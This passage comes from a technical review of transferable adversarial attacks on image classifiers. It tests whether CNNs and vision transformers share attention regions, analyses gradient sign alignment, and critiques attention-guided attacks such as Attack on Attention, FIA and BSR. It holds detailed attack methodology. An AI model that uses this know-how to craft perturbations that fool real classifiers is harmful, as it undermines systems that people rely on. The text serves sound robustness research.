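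Training can also change the attention map of a single architecture. When Stefani and colleagues froze most of the ViT and trained only its output layer and class token, its map's overlap with the radiologist's gaze rose from 0.48 to 0.65, while its accuracy fell from 81.3% to 73.8%. Comparing one CNN with one transformer therefore shows how far those two trained models agree, but generalizing to their families requires many more models.

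The choice of mapping method is also a confound. Stefani and colleagues used variants of class activation mapping for the CNN and relevance propagation for the ViT, so a difference between the maps could come from the model or from the method. Using Grad-CAM for both does not solve this, because it locates objects poorly on some transformers. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, a random point fell inside the box around the object 61% of the time. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside it 98% of the time on a CNN but only 55% on EfficientViT, a transformer with a simplified form of attention. For the related Grad-CAM++, the figures were 97% on the CNN and 49% on ViT-B/16. A method that locates objects worse than a random point will make a transformer seem to attend to different places from a CNN, regardless of which parts of the image the transformer uses.

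### Testing one model's map on another

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, compare models with a method they call cross-testing instead of an overlap score. They compute a heat map for one model and check whether a second model can recognise the image from the areas that score highest on the map. They start from a heavily blurred image, restore the sharp pixels in order of their score, and average the second model's confidence along the way. They then rescale this average so that the fully blurred image scores 0 and the original scores 1. The score can exceed 1 because a model can be more confident about a partly restored image than about the original.

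The study applied iGOS++, which searches for small areas with a large effect on the model's confidence, to the first 5,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. Four of the 19 networks show the pattern, two of them CNNs (VGG-19 and ResNet-50) and two transformers (Swin-T and DeiT-S).

| Model that classifies the image | Map from VGG-19 | Map from ResNet-50 | Map from Swin-T | Map from DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
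| VGG-19 | 0.944 | 0.863 | 0.715 | 0.699 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.880 | 0.926 | 0.767 | 0.758 |
| Swin-T | 0.824 | 0.818 | 0.943 | 0.788 |
| DeiT-S | 0.853 | 0.854 | 0.848 | 1.008 |

Each model does best with its own map, and the two CNNs do clearly better with each other's maps than with the transformers' maps. Jiang and colleagues plotted all 19 networks by similarity and found separate groups for older CNNs, newer CNNs, transformers and ConvNeXt models (CNNs with some transformer-like design choices). They conclude that the groups use different visual features, though they add that all the networks use similar ones on many individual images.

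The transformers fit the family pattern less well, since a CNN's map is as good a guide for DeiT-S and Swin-T as another transformer's. DeiT-S scores about the same with a map from ResNet-50 as with one from Swin-T, and Swin-T scores higher with either CNN's map than with the one from DeiT-S. All the scores are high, but the scale does not show how much of that comes simply from uncovering the object.

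The scores are also asymmetric. DeiT-S scores 0.854 with a map from ResNet-50, while ResNet-50 scores 0.758 with a map from DeiT-S. The gap grew when Jiang and colleagues replaced the hidden pixels with zeros instead of a blur, which gave scores of 0.687 and 0.451. A symmetric measure such as IoU cannot show this difference. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the older CNNs rely on a small set of features, most of which the newer networks also use.

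Tolerance of missing information may explain part of the gap. Jiang and colleagues divided images into 49 patches and searched for the smallest sets of patches that kept at least 90% of a model's original confidence. They then removed patches from these sets and counted the subsets that still kept half of the original confidence, finding about 300 per image for ResNet-50, 2,400 for DeiT-S and 7,300 for Swin-T. A transformer that tolerates missing patches can do well with a map that leaves out some of what it normally uses. Self-attention is not the only reason for this tolerance, since switching a variant of Swin-T from layer normalisation to batch normalisation, the kind common in CNNs, cut the count from about 4,300 to 900.

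The same search shows a limit of comparing models by one heat map each. ResNet-50 had on average almost seven different sufficient sets per image, each of about seven patches. It might recognise the goldfinch from its head and throat or, with those covered, from its wing and tail. Two models' heat maps can therefore differ, with most of the weight on the head in one and on the wing in the other, even though both models can use either part.

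### Masking the area that a CNN attends to

An experiment by Zou and colleagues seems to show a clear split between CNNs and vision transformers (ViTs). In 1,000 random ImageNet images, they replaced the area that ResNet-18 attended to with random noise. They classified the masked images with one CNN (ResNet-50) and two ViTs (DeiT-S and ViT-S). As they masked more of the area, CNN accuracy fell by up to 30%, but ViT accuracy fell by no more than 10%.

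Zou and colleagues infer that ViTs probably focus on areas outside a CNN's attention, and they built an attack called NAMEA on that idea. The experiment shows that ResNet-50 depends more on the information in ResNet-18's attention area than the two transformers do. This is stronger evidence than a visual resemblance between heat maps because it measures the effect of changing the image, but it does not show where the transformers focus.

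One alternative explanation is that ViTs tolerate occlusion better than CNNs wherever it falls. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Naseer and colleagues removed a random half of the regions of ImageNet images. DeiT-S kept an accuracy of 70%, while ResNet-50 fell to 0.1%. Because the regions were chosen at random, different attention cannot explain that gap. If a transformer loses little accuracy when half the image is missing, it should also lose little when the area a CNN relies on most is masked, even if the transformer normally relies on the same area.

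Two controls would separate these explanations. The first would mask random areas of the same size, to measure how much accuracy each model loses to occlusion in general. The second would mask the area that a ViT attends to. If ViT accuracy then fell sharply and CNN accuracy barely moved, that would be strong evidence that the two models rely on different regions. If the CNN again lost more accuracy, the first result would mostly reflect that the CNN is more sensitive to occlusion. The removal test by Chefer and colleagues gives some evidence that ViTs are sensitive to which area is removed.

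ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 also have nearly the same design, so a VGG or Inception network as the target would better test whether CNNs as a family share an area.

Zou and colleagues were surprised to find that, after masking, the attention of the different models overlapped strongly, both within and across families. This fits the chance calculation. Suppose the bird fills 40% of the image, the noise covers half of the bird, and each model attends to 15% of the image, all within the visible half. Each attended area now takes up three quarters of the visible bird, so the IoU expected by chance is 0.60, compared with 0.23 on the original image. The overlap may be higher only because the models have fewer useful regions left to attend to.

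Even with all the controls, masking would be an indirect test of sensitivity, because noise changes the pixels far more than an adversarial perturbation does. A transformer could still recognize the bird from its wing when the head is masked, yet respond strongly to a small, well-chosen change to the head.

### When the attack aims at a chosen class

The maps discussed so far are for the correct label, and they agree because they focus on the object in the photograph. A targeted attack tries to make the model output one particular wrong label, such as "marmoset" for a picture with no monkey in it. Zeng and colleagues accept Wu and colleagues' observation that attention tends to overlap across models for the correct class, but argue that it differs much more in targeted attacks.

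In their example, they perturbed a photograph of a flower crown so that VGG-16 would label it "marmoset", and computed Grad-CAM maps for that label. The map highlighted the lower part of the crown on VGG-16 and the lower right of the image on ResNet-50. The perturbation failed on all three other CNNs they tested. The disagreement between the maps is unsurprising, because the photograph contains no marmoset for both to highlight. In the earlier calculation, the chance overlap of two 20% regions then falls back from 0.33 to 0.11.

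To measure the mismatch, Zeng and colleagues defined coverage as the share of the target model's region that also lies in the surrogate's region:

$$C = \frac{|A_{\text{target}} \cap A_{\text{surrogate}}|}{|A_{\text{target}}|}$$

To address this, they aimed at the chosen class in many places at once. They divided the image into 16 blocks and, at each step, attacked nine randomly chosen blocks separately, along with the whole image. The table compares this "everywhere" attack with the plain one. Both used VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. The coverage figures are averages over 200 images.

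| Target model | Coverage, plain | Coverage, everywhere | Success, plain (%) | Success, everywhere (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.378 | 0.645 | 0.3 | 16.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.383 | 0.638 | 0.5 | 15.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.251 | 0.504 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

Here "success" means that the target gives the chosen label, which is much harder to achieve than causing any error. Coverage and success rise together, and both times the three targets rank in the same order on both measures. The shared-region hypothesis predicts this kind of relationship, but three CNNs, two of them almost tied, are very few data points. In the plain attack, the surrogate's region covered 38% of ResNet-50's region, yet the attack succeeded 0.3% of the time, so considerable overlap can go with almost no transfer.

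The chance baseline for coverage is the fraction of the image that the surrogate's region fills. A region that fills 40% of the image will on average cover 40% of any region placed at random. The everywhere attack gives the surrogate's map several focal areas instead of one, which may well enlarge its region. Coverage could therefore rise even if the target's attention were unrelated to the surrogate's.

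High coverage could also be a result of transfer instead of its cause, because Zeng and colleagues computed the maps on images that already contained the perturbation. If the attack succeeds and ResNet-50 labels the picture "marmoset", its map for that label will highlight the places where the perturbation created marmoset-like features, and the surrogate's map highlights the same places. Maps of the clean image would avoid this problem.

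## Why a shared region need not produce a shared error

Two models can be sensitive in the same places and still not be fooled by the same perturbation. A map of sensitive regions shows the size of the gradient at each pixel but not its sign, which determines whether brightening or darkening the pixel raises the loss.

### What the surrogate's perturbation does to the target

Let s_i be the gradient of the surrogate's loss at pixel value i, and t_i the gradient of the target's loss at the same place. For a small change δ, the target's loss rises by approximately the sum of δ_i t_i. A sign-gradient attack sets every δ_i to ε times the sign of s_i, so

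$$\Delta J_{\text{target}} \approx \epsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(s_i)\, t_i = \epsilon \sum_i a_i\, |t_i|$$

where a_i is +1 if the two gradients have the same sign at pixel i and −1 if they have opposite signs. The location of the target's sensitive regions fixes the sizes |t_i|. Whether each one adds to the total or subtracts from it depends on direction.

An image with four pixels is enough to show the problem.

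| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Target gradient | 3 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Direction of the change | up | up | up | down |
| Effect on the target's loss (units of ε) | +3 | −2 | +1 | +1 |

Changing all four pixels raises the target's loss by 3ε. Pixels 1 and 2 are the most sensitive in both models, so their top regions overlap completely, yet changing only those two pixels raises the target's loss by just 1ε. The attacker could not predict this drop from the surrogate, whose loss rises by 8ε under the full attack and 6ε under the restricted one. The restricted attack therefore keeps three quarters of the effect on the surrogate but only a third of the effect on the target.

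Opposite signs at a shared pixel are easy to imagine in a real photograph. Suppose the surrogate's second choice for the goldfinch is "canary" and the target's is "indigo bunting", a blue bird. Both models are sensitive to the yellow breast, but making it yellower might push the surrogate towards "canary" and the target away from "indigo bunting".

It helps to write r for the share of the target's total gradient size that lies at pixels where the signs agree. The rise in loss is then

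$$\Delta J_{\text{target}} \approx \epsilon\,(2r-1)\sum_i |t_i|$$

In the example, r is 5/7. At r = 1 the perturbation works as well as one made on the target model, and at r = 0.5 it has no first-order effect, no matter how closely the two models' maps match.

The argument for aiming at a shared region therefore also depends on gradients agreeing better there than elsewhere. *TESSER* (2025), which describes an attack on vision transformers, explicitly assumes that gradients at semantically important patches are more aligned across models. It cites interpretability research and its own Grad-CAM maps in support. Grad-CAM maps do not show which way to change the pixels, so they are weak support for a claim about gradient alignment.

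### Why the kind of budget matters

Even if the premise is true, it may not justify leaving the rest of the image unperturbed. Suppose the shared region holds 60% of the target's gradient size, and the source and target gradients agree in sign on 60% of that, compared with 55% outside the region. The region then contributes 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.12 of the largest possible rise in loss, and the rest of the image contributes 0.4 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.04. Restricting the attack to the region loses a quarter of its effect, even though the region is more sensitive and better aligned.

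As in the earlier linear example, the per-pixel limit prevents the attack from making up the loss inside the region. Leaving an area out therefore helps only if the signs there disagree on balance, weighted by the target's gradient sizes. (An experiment with masks of different sizes, covered below with trained perturbation generators, fits this analysis.)

A limit on the total, or Euclidean, size of the perturbation works differently. It caps the square root of the summed squared changes, so whatever the attack saves on one pixel it can spend on another. The best perturbation on the surrogate is then proportional to the gradient itself, and the target's loss rises by

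$$\Delta J_{\text{target}} \approx \epsilon\, \frac{\sum_i s_i t_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}}$$

These are the results for the four-pixel example under the two kinds of budget. The columns use different units, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Pixels the attack may change | Rise in target loss, per-pixel limit | Rise in target loss, Euclidean limit |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 3 | 2.13 |
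| The shared two (1 and 2) | 1 | 1.79 |
| Pixel 1 alone | 3 | 3.00 |
| All except pixel 2 | 5 | 3.30 |

Under the Euclidean limit, concentrating the perturbation on pixel 1 raises the gain from 2.13 to 3.00. Concentrating it on the shared pair still lowers the gain, because much of the freed budget goes to a pixel where the change helps the target model. The best row in both columns leaves out pixel 2, the second most sensitive pixel in both models, but an attacker who sees only the surrogate cannot know to leave it out.

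If a region holds a share p of the surrogate's summed squared gradient and a share q of the sum of the products s_i t_i, restricting a Euclidean attack to it multiplies the gain by q/√p. Concentration therefore helps only when q exceeds √p. For example, a region with 81% of the squared gradient must supply more than 90% of the sum of the products. If the two gradients point in exactly the same direction everywhere, q equals p and concentration always reduces the gain. The region must therefore be better aligned than its surroundings under a Euclidean limit too, but the requirement is weaker than under a per-pixel limit, because concentration can help even when the excluded area contributed a little to the gain.

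A third kind of budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. To first order, the best attack then concentrates the entire change on the pixel with the largest surrogate gradient. Nearly all the image attacks covered so far use the per-pixel limit, which is the least favourable of the three for attacks confined to one region.

### Gradient alignment as a predictor of transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used this kind of first-order analysis to derive predictors of transfer. For a Euclidean budget, the loss the surrogate's perturbation adds on the target, divided by what the target's own best perturbation would add, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

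$$R = \frac{\sum_i s_i t_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i t_i^2}}$$

Gradient alignment is 1 when the surrogate's and target's gradients point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated, and 0.55 in the four-pixel example. The other two predictors are the size of the target's gradient, which determines how much any perturbation can affect the target, and how much the surrogate's loss varies when it is retrained on a different sample of data. If the loss surface changes a lot between samples, the perturbation probably depends on a quirk of one training set.

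Alignment between two models is the same in both directions, but the damage also scales with the size of the target's gradient, so it differs by direction. Swapping the two models in the example raises the Euclidean gain from 2.13 to 2.58. Such a difference in gradient size could produce the uneven transfer that Goodfellow and colleagues found between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one.

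The main experiment used images of the handwritten digits 8 and 9, each with 784 pixels. Demontis and colleagues trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on 5,900 different ones. They sent no queries to the targets and perturbed 1,000 test images, limiting the Euclidean size of each perturbation. They repeated the experiment ten times. The models came from six learning algorithms, including support vector machines, random forests and small neural networks, each in a high-complexity and a low-complexity version. A model's complexity is how freely it can fit its training data, and they controlled it with settings such as weight decay.

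Gradient alignment correlated significantly with the similarity between the surrogate's and the target's perturbations. It also correlated with the target's error under the transferred attack relative to its error under a direct one. Low-complexity surrogates produced perturbations that transferred better, and low-complexity targets were harder to fool. Both differences were significant for every algorithm tested (p < 0.01). Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did about as well.

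A second experiment, on Android malware, confirmed the pattern, with p-values of 0.02 or less. The attack could add at most 30 of 5,000 yes-or-no features to an app, a budget of the third kind. Random forests, which had been easy to fool on the digits, were much harder to fool on the malware. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the budget, because a Euclidean attack changes almost every pixel and so disturbs nearly every tree, while adding a few features leaves most trees unaffected. The data also differed between the experiments, so the budget may not be the only reason.

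These results are good evidence that direction matters, but they come from an easy case. With only two classes there is just one wrong label, so models cannot disagree about which wrong label to choose, as they can when they misclassify a goldfinch. The experiments also did not test transfer between a CNN and a transformer.

In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) investigated why adversarial training with a small budget makes a network a better surrogate, while a large budget makes it a worse one. They measured gradient similarity, using the same cosine, and smoothness, meaning how little the gradient changes with distance from the image. Adversarial training made surrogates smoother, with most of the gain at small budgets, but steadily reduced their similarity to the targets. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise and fall in transfer to this trade-off. Their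 results partly conflict with the earlier finding that more strongly regularised surrogates are better on average, because the smoothest networks were not the best surrogates.

They found that smoothness and gradient similarity also mattered with other training methods. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, perturbations made on a normally trained surrogate fooled a VGG-16 target 71.4% of the time. Training the surrogate with heavy Mixup, which blends pairs of images, cut this to 27.6% and also reduced gradient similarity. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that still work when slightly changed, raised the success rate to 94.1%. But each training method changes smoothness and similarity together, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of either.

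Differences in training can have a much larger effect than differences between model families. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) used a ResNet-50 as the surrogate throughout and varied only its adversarial training budget. They then attacked two transformers with a momentum attack at 16/255.

| Training budget of the ResNet-50 surrogate | Success on Swin-B (%) | Success on ViT-B (%) |
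|---|---|---|
| None (normal training) | 41.2 | 34.4 |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4 | 91.8 |
| 2/255 | 78.4 | 87.8 |
| 8/255 | 44.4 | 62.6 |

Perturbations made on a CNN surrogate can thus transfer to transformers about nine times in ten without any change to the surrogate's architecture. Jiang and Chen did not measure whether the surrogate's attention map changed. It may have, so a defender of the shared-region hypothesis could argue that such a change explains the transfer. The defender would then have to explain why the overlap improves so sharply at 0.5/255 and has mostly gone again at 8/255.

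Training also affects gradient alignment across architectures. *RobustBlack* (2024) measured cosine similarity between gradients on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that adversarially trained targets aligned better with adversarially trained surrogates than with ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. One explanation for why gradients align at all is that models learn the same non-robust features, and this explanation also comes up for very different architectures.

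### How far the first-order argument reaches

The derivations above treat the gradient as constant across the whole perturbation, which is a poor approximation for ordinary image classifiers. Jiang and Chen compared each model's gradient at the clean image with its gradient after random changes of at most 1/255 per pixel value. The average cosine was 0.90 for ViT-B/16, 0.64 for ResNet-50 and 0.36 for Swin-B. An attack at 16/255 allows changes up to 16 times as large. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 the cosine was 0.98, so the approximation should hold better for that model.

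The perturbation is also larger than it looks, because changing each of the 150,528 values of a colour image by 16/255 gives it a Euclidean length of about 24. The first-order formula can therefore be wrong by up to half the squared length times the loss's greatest curvature, or nearly 300 times that curvature. Recalculating the surrogate's gradient at each step keeps the perturbation effective on the surrogate, but not necessarily on the target, whose gradient may turn in another direction along the way.

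Alignment at the clean image can therefore fail to reflect what happens later in the attack. In a study of random resizing and padding, Jiang and Chen tested whether the resulting change in sign agreement predicted which individual images would start or stop fooling the target. The change measured at the clean image did not (a correlation of 0.02). Alignment averaged over the attack's ten steps had a real but modest correlation with the outcome (a median of 0.22 in size). The best predictor they found, the target's margin for the correct label tracked over all ten steps, reached 0.34, which accounts for about 12% of the variation.

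*FlyHack* (2026), a study of models of the fruit fly's visual system, provides similar evidence from a small comparison. Perturbations transferred between small CNNs of the same size half the time, although the average cosine between their gradients was slightly negative, at −0.08. Because each condition had only six ordered pairs of networks, the study treats the transfer rates as merely descriptive.

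A rise in loss also causes an error only when another label scores higher than the correct one, and models differ in how large a rise that requires. Demontis and colleagues found that the model with the largest gradients was not the most vulnerable, and they warn against comparing gradient sizes across learning algorithms.

Shared location still does not explain transfer. If the gradients change direction during the attack, a map of their sizes at the clean image is also out of date. The first-order argument shows that overlap is not sufficient for transfer and that sign agreement is the missing quantity, but it cannot predict the success rate of a ten-step attack.

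### Controls for a test of the hypothesis

An attack guided by attention may beat its baseline for reasons unrelated to a shared region. A convincing test needs at least these controls:

1. Random regions of equal area. Under a per-pixel limit, a larger region usually gives a stronger attack, so the comparison should use regions of the same size and similar compactness. If random regions work as well, the location did not matter.
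2. An object mask. Attacking the outline of the bird, or a random part of it with the same area as the attention region, shows whether the map contributes anything beyond finding the bird.
3. Equal surrogates and budgets. If an attack takes maps from a CNN and a transformer, its baseline should take gradients from both. The limit, the number of steps and the software should match too. Jiang and Chen ran nominally the same momentum attack from the same surrogate on Swin-B in two libraries and got 68.6% and 42.2%, because the default settings differed.
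4. No target queries. The target's outputs should play no part in choosing the region, the threshold or the stopping point. Jiang and Chen's scripts stop if a model appears as both surrogate and target.
5. Targets from unseen families. A family that supplied a map or a gradient is no longer a fair test of transfer to a new one.

Results on familiar targets can be misleading about how well an attack transfers to other types of model. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) tested 12 attacks on 18 models of four types: CNNs, transformers, spiking networks and networks that adapt their computation to the image. A plain iterative attack from ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121, another CNN, 49.0% of the time, but fooled ViT-B/16, a transformer, only 2.3% of the time. The ranking of attacks also depended on the target. An attack that skips nonlinear layers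 when computing gradients succeeded more often than one that favours skip connections on DenseNet-121 (92.9% against 84.6%), but less often on ViT-B/16 (9.5% against 13.4%).

With public models, a researcher can also measure sign agreement by computing the target's gradient inside and outside the shared region after the attack. Repeating the measurement at every step of the attack would account for gradients that change direction. If agreement is no higher inside the region than outside, any advantage of attacking there must come from something else.

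## Attacks that disrupt the attention map of one model

Around 2020, researchers began to build attention maps into the loss that an attack optimizes. These attacks use one surrogate model and let every pixel change up to the budget, so they avoid the drawbacks of confining the perturbation to a region. The map affects only the direction in which each pixel changes. Researchers hope that disrupting one model's map will also disrupt other models' maps, because the maps are similar.

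### Attack on Attention

In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet*, Chen, He and colleagues (2020) assume that networks share heat maps. They illustrate this assumption with three photographs and the maps of three CNNs, VGG-19, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. Their method, Attack on Attention, uses a form of relevance propagation to compute a map h(x, y) of image x for label y, then changes the image step by step to lower a loss defined on the map.

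They tried several such losses with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table averages their results over seven other CNNs.

| What the attack does | Average error of the targets (%) |
|---|---|
| Raises the cross-entropy loss (baseline) | 44.1 |
| Lowers the total of the map for the correct label | 48.3 |
| Changes the pattern of that map as much as possible | 48.2 |
| Lowers the difference between the totals for the correct label and the runner-up | 37.8 |
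| Lowers the ratio of these totals | 54.1 |
| Lowers the ratio and raises the cross-entropy loss | 57.4 |

The last row is the finished attack, which lowers

$$L = \log\|h(x',y)\|_1 - \log\|h(x',s)\|_1 - \lambda J(x',y)$$

where s is the second most likely label, the bars with subscript 1 add up the absolute scores in a map, and λ is 1,000.

Using the ratio instead of the difference raised the average by 16 points, although both losses use the same maps. Suppose the totals are 8 for "goldfinch" and 2 for "canary". Lowering the first by 2 or raising the second by 2 reduces the difference equally. But the logarithm of the ratio falls by 0.29 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so the ratio loss favours raising the total for the wrong label.

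Only the loss that changes the map's pattern depends on where the scores lie. The others use totals, which would stay the same if all the scores moved from the bird's head to its tail. The pattern loss gained about four points over cross-entropy, and the ratio loss gained ten. The losses that use totals may still act mainly on the bird, because its scores are high. But most of the improvement came from terms that don't reward moving attention anywhere, so the results only weakly support an explanation based on shared locations.

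Chen and colleagues tested five surrogates against seven other CNNs each, and Attack on Attention beat cross-entropy in all 35 pairs, by 4 to 19 points. However, an older technique that averages gradients over darkened copies of the image did about as well without any attention map. From ResNet-50, cross-entropy with this technique reached an average of 58.0%, and Attack on Attention without it reached 57.0%. Together they reached 71.8%, so the two gains are mostly additive.

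Chen and colleagues used the combined attack on VGG-19 to perturb all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, and published the result as DAmageNet. Thirteen undefended networks each misclassified more than 85% of these images. One was VGG-19 itself, so only the other 12 test transfer. All 13 were CNNs, drawn from the VGG, ResNet, DenseNet, Inception, Inception-ResNet, Xception and NASNet designs. In the paper, transfer across families means transfer between designs such as these, not from CNNs to transformers.

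The error rates include images that the networks would have misclassified anyway. ResNet-152 was wrong on 28.7% of the original images and 86.8% of the images perturbed using a single VGG network. If the attack corrected none of the network's mistakes, it still changed about 81% of the answers that had been right. The error rate of a ResNeXt-101 with built-in denoising blocks rose only from 32.2% to 35.4%.

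### Adding the map to the classification loss

Wu and colleagues proposed a related attack in the same year. They keep the usual classification loss and add a term for the change in the surrogate's Grad-CAM map. In outline, the attack maximises

$$J(x',y) + \lambda\, D\big(A(x',y),\,A(x,y)\big)$$

where A is the map, D measures the distance between two maps, and λ sets the weight of the new term. Wu and colleagues call this a regulariser, because it should keep the attack from relying on features that only the surrogate uses.

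They report better results than earlier attacks, both on the surrogate and on other models. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, however, the attack did only about as well as plain iterative sign steps on VGG-16 (35.8%) and ViT (7.6%), with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The benchmark's version may differ from the original in ways that affect these results, such as the weight λ or the layer that supplies the map. At the very least, the benefit of the attention term depends on the implementation.

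### Importance weights inside the network

Later attacks applied this idea to the features of an intermediate layer rather than to a heat map over the image. The best known is the Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA), which Wang, Guo and colleagues introduced in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2021). They argue that a network learns features of the object along with "noisy" features specific to that network, and that earlier attacks distorted both indiscriminately.

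FIA first estimates how much each feature matters. It deletes random pixels from the clean image, computes the gradient of the correct label's score with respect to the layer's features f_k, and repeats this for N random masks M_n. The importance weights Δ are the sum of these gradients, scaled to unit length by C:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial\, \ell(x \odot M_n,\, y)}{\partial f_k}$$

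Here ℓ is the score for the correct label. Features of the object should survive the masking and keep similar gradients, while the gradients of the network's own quirks should vary and largely cancel out. The attack then lowers the weighted sum of the features:

$$L(x') = \sum \Delta \odot f_k(x')$$

For example, if two features have values 3 and 1 and weights 0.8 and −0.6, their weighted sum is 1.8. A perturbation that changes both values to 2 lowers the sum to 0.4 because it weakens the feature that supports the label and strengthens the one that counts against it.

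FIA's weights carry more information than a Grad-CAM map because, unlike Grad-CAM, FIA keeps negative values and has a separate weight for each position. If the weights were the plain gradient at the clean image, the change in the weighted sum would be the first-order change in the label's score. FIA therefore uses importance to decide where to push and in which direction to push each feature. Any success could come from the better direction, without a shared region.

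In FIA's original tests, adversarial examples made on Inception-v3 fooled ResNet-50 70.4% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the momentum attack and 42.6% for an attack that distorts intermediate features without weighting them. The second comparison suggests that the weights help, but FIA also averages over masked copies of the input, which resembles the random input transformations that improve transfer on their own. All the normally trained targets were Inception, ResNet or VGG networks.

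*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces NAA, which measures a neuron's importance by its estimated contribution to the model's output. NAA estimates this contribution for each neuron in a chosen layer by adding up gradients along a path of images. This makes it less likely to miss a neuron whose influence has levelled off at a single point, as a gradient taken only at that point can.

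FIA's weights also stay fixed while the image changes. In *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack*, He, Li and colleagues (2022) argue that fixed weights cannot keep describing how the network behaves, so they recalculate the weights at each step and include a decaying average of the earlier ones. This fits Jiang and Chen's evidence that gradients at the clean image poorly predict what happens later in an attack.

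### Maps that disagree and maps that are too narrow

Two groups of researchers accepted that attention matters but questioned whether one surrogate's map is a good enough guide to it. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation* compares Grad-CAM maps of perturbed images and finds that the surrogate's maps differ from the target's, even when the attack uses random input transformations. It proposes making perturbations whose maps stay consistent across models. Since only one model is available, it varies the image instead of the model.

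The BSR attack cuts the image into a 2 × 2 grid, shuffles the four blocks and rotates each by up to 24 degrees. Inception-v3 still recognises about 87% of the shuffled images, but its heat maps differ from those of the original images, even after the blocks are put back in order. At each step the attack averages the gradient over 20 such shuffled images, so the perturbation has to work under many patterns of attention.

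Shuffling has an advantage over covering part of the bird because a covered block supplies no useful gradient. In the 2026 benchmark, BSR fooled ViT 54.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for an attack that masks blocks in turn. But an attack that mixes in the visual style of other pictures, a change with no particular connection to heat maps, reached 56.7%. BSR clearly works, but it is harder to establish that it works by making heat maps consistent, since averaging over varied images tends to improve transfer anyway.

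Wan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Whale Falls, All Thrive*, find that a surrogate's map usually concentrates too much on the most critical area, so an attack that disrupts this area may leave other useful regions intact. Their enhanced image transformation (EIT) guides the perturbation to disrupt those regions as well, and they report that it reduces the differences between models' maps. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) attributes the narrow focus to training, which rewards a network for finding the most discriminative part of an object, so the network makes little use of other informative parts. The paper's attack enlarges and rotates separate blocks of the image to spread the surrogate's attention over the whole object.

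This correction agrees with Jiang and colleagues' finding that one model can recognise an object from several different sets of patches. An attack that disrupts only the goldfinch's head leaves the wing and tail for another model to use. The correction also weakens the original premise, because if one model's map is too narrow to describe what other models rely on, the overlap between maps can't fully explain why perturbations transfer.

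Broad coverage also seems to help targeted attacks, but other methods can help more. In the benchmark's targeted tests, with perturbations made on ResNet-50, the everywhere attack by Zeng and colleagues, which tries to insert the chosen class throughout the image, made ViT give the chosen label 23.0% of the time. An attack that learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step reached 41.5%.

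Kim (2023), in *Diverse Generative Perturbations on Attention Space for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, varies the disruption at random. He argues that an attack that always follows one direction can get stuck on a perturbation that suits only its surrogate. His Attentive-Diversity Attack trains a network to produce perturbations from an image and a random code. The training rewards a large change in a map based on Grad-CAM, and different codes should disrupt different features. Kim also rescales each channel of the map, because otherwise the network learns to disturb only the few strongest channels. In the benchmark, this attack fooled VGG-16 89.4% of the time but ViT only 18.1%, so the variety did not close the gap between the families.

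### Cause or effect

Researchers often cite heat maps of perturbed images as evidence that these attacks work by misdirecting attention. Chen and colleagues show an image of a salamander whose attention map on DenseNet-121 scatters after an attack on VGG-19. Wang, Guo and colleagues show attention shifting away from the object on both the surrogate and the target model. *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Activation Rectification and Preservation* (2018) explicitly attributes the wrong prediction partly to the shift of attention.

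The map may instead change because the prediction changed. In a network such as ResNet-50, class activation mapping splits a label's score into a share for each position, so a weaker map and a lower score can be two measurements of the same change. Suppose the score for "goldfinch" is 10, made up of shares of 6, 3, 1 and 0 from four areas. Any attack that cuts the score to 2 must leave shares that add up to 2, whether or not its loss includes an attention term. The shares could become 1.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, which would make the map much weaker but leave it identical after rescaling.

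A change in the map's pattern is therefore more informative than a drop in its total, but it doesn't prove that the map caused the error. In the airliner example from Selvaraju and colleagues, the maps stayed in place, so an error can occur without a shift of attention. Shifting attention further also doesn't always improve transfer, as A-SAGE's poor results from ViT-B to ResNet-50 showed.

*Attention, Please!* also trains a network to produce similar attention maps for the original and the perturbed image. This intervention is potentially better evidence than pictures, because if it made the network more robust, attention might play a causal role. But the training also exposes the network to perturbed images, which could improve robustness regardless of any change in the maps.

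A more direct test would compare perturbations that raise the surrogate's loss equally but change its attention map by different amounts. If the perturbations that changed the map more also fooled more targets, disrupting attention would contribute something beyond the surrogate's error. The experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close, because their attacks fooled ResNet-50 nearly every time, whichever loss they used. But equal error rates do not imply equal rises in loss. One attack may barely push the image across the decision boundary while another pushes it far beyond, and the second would probably transfer better even if both changed the map in the same way.

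### Comparison under one protocol

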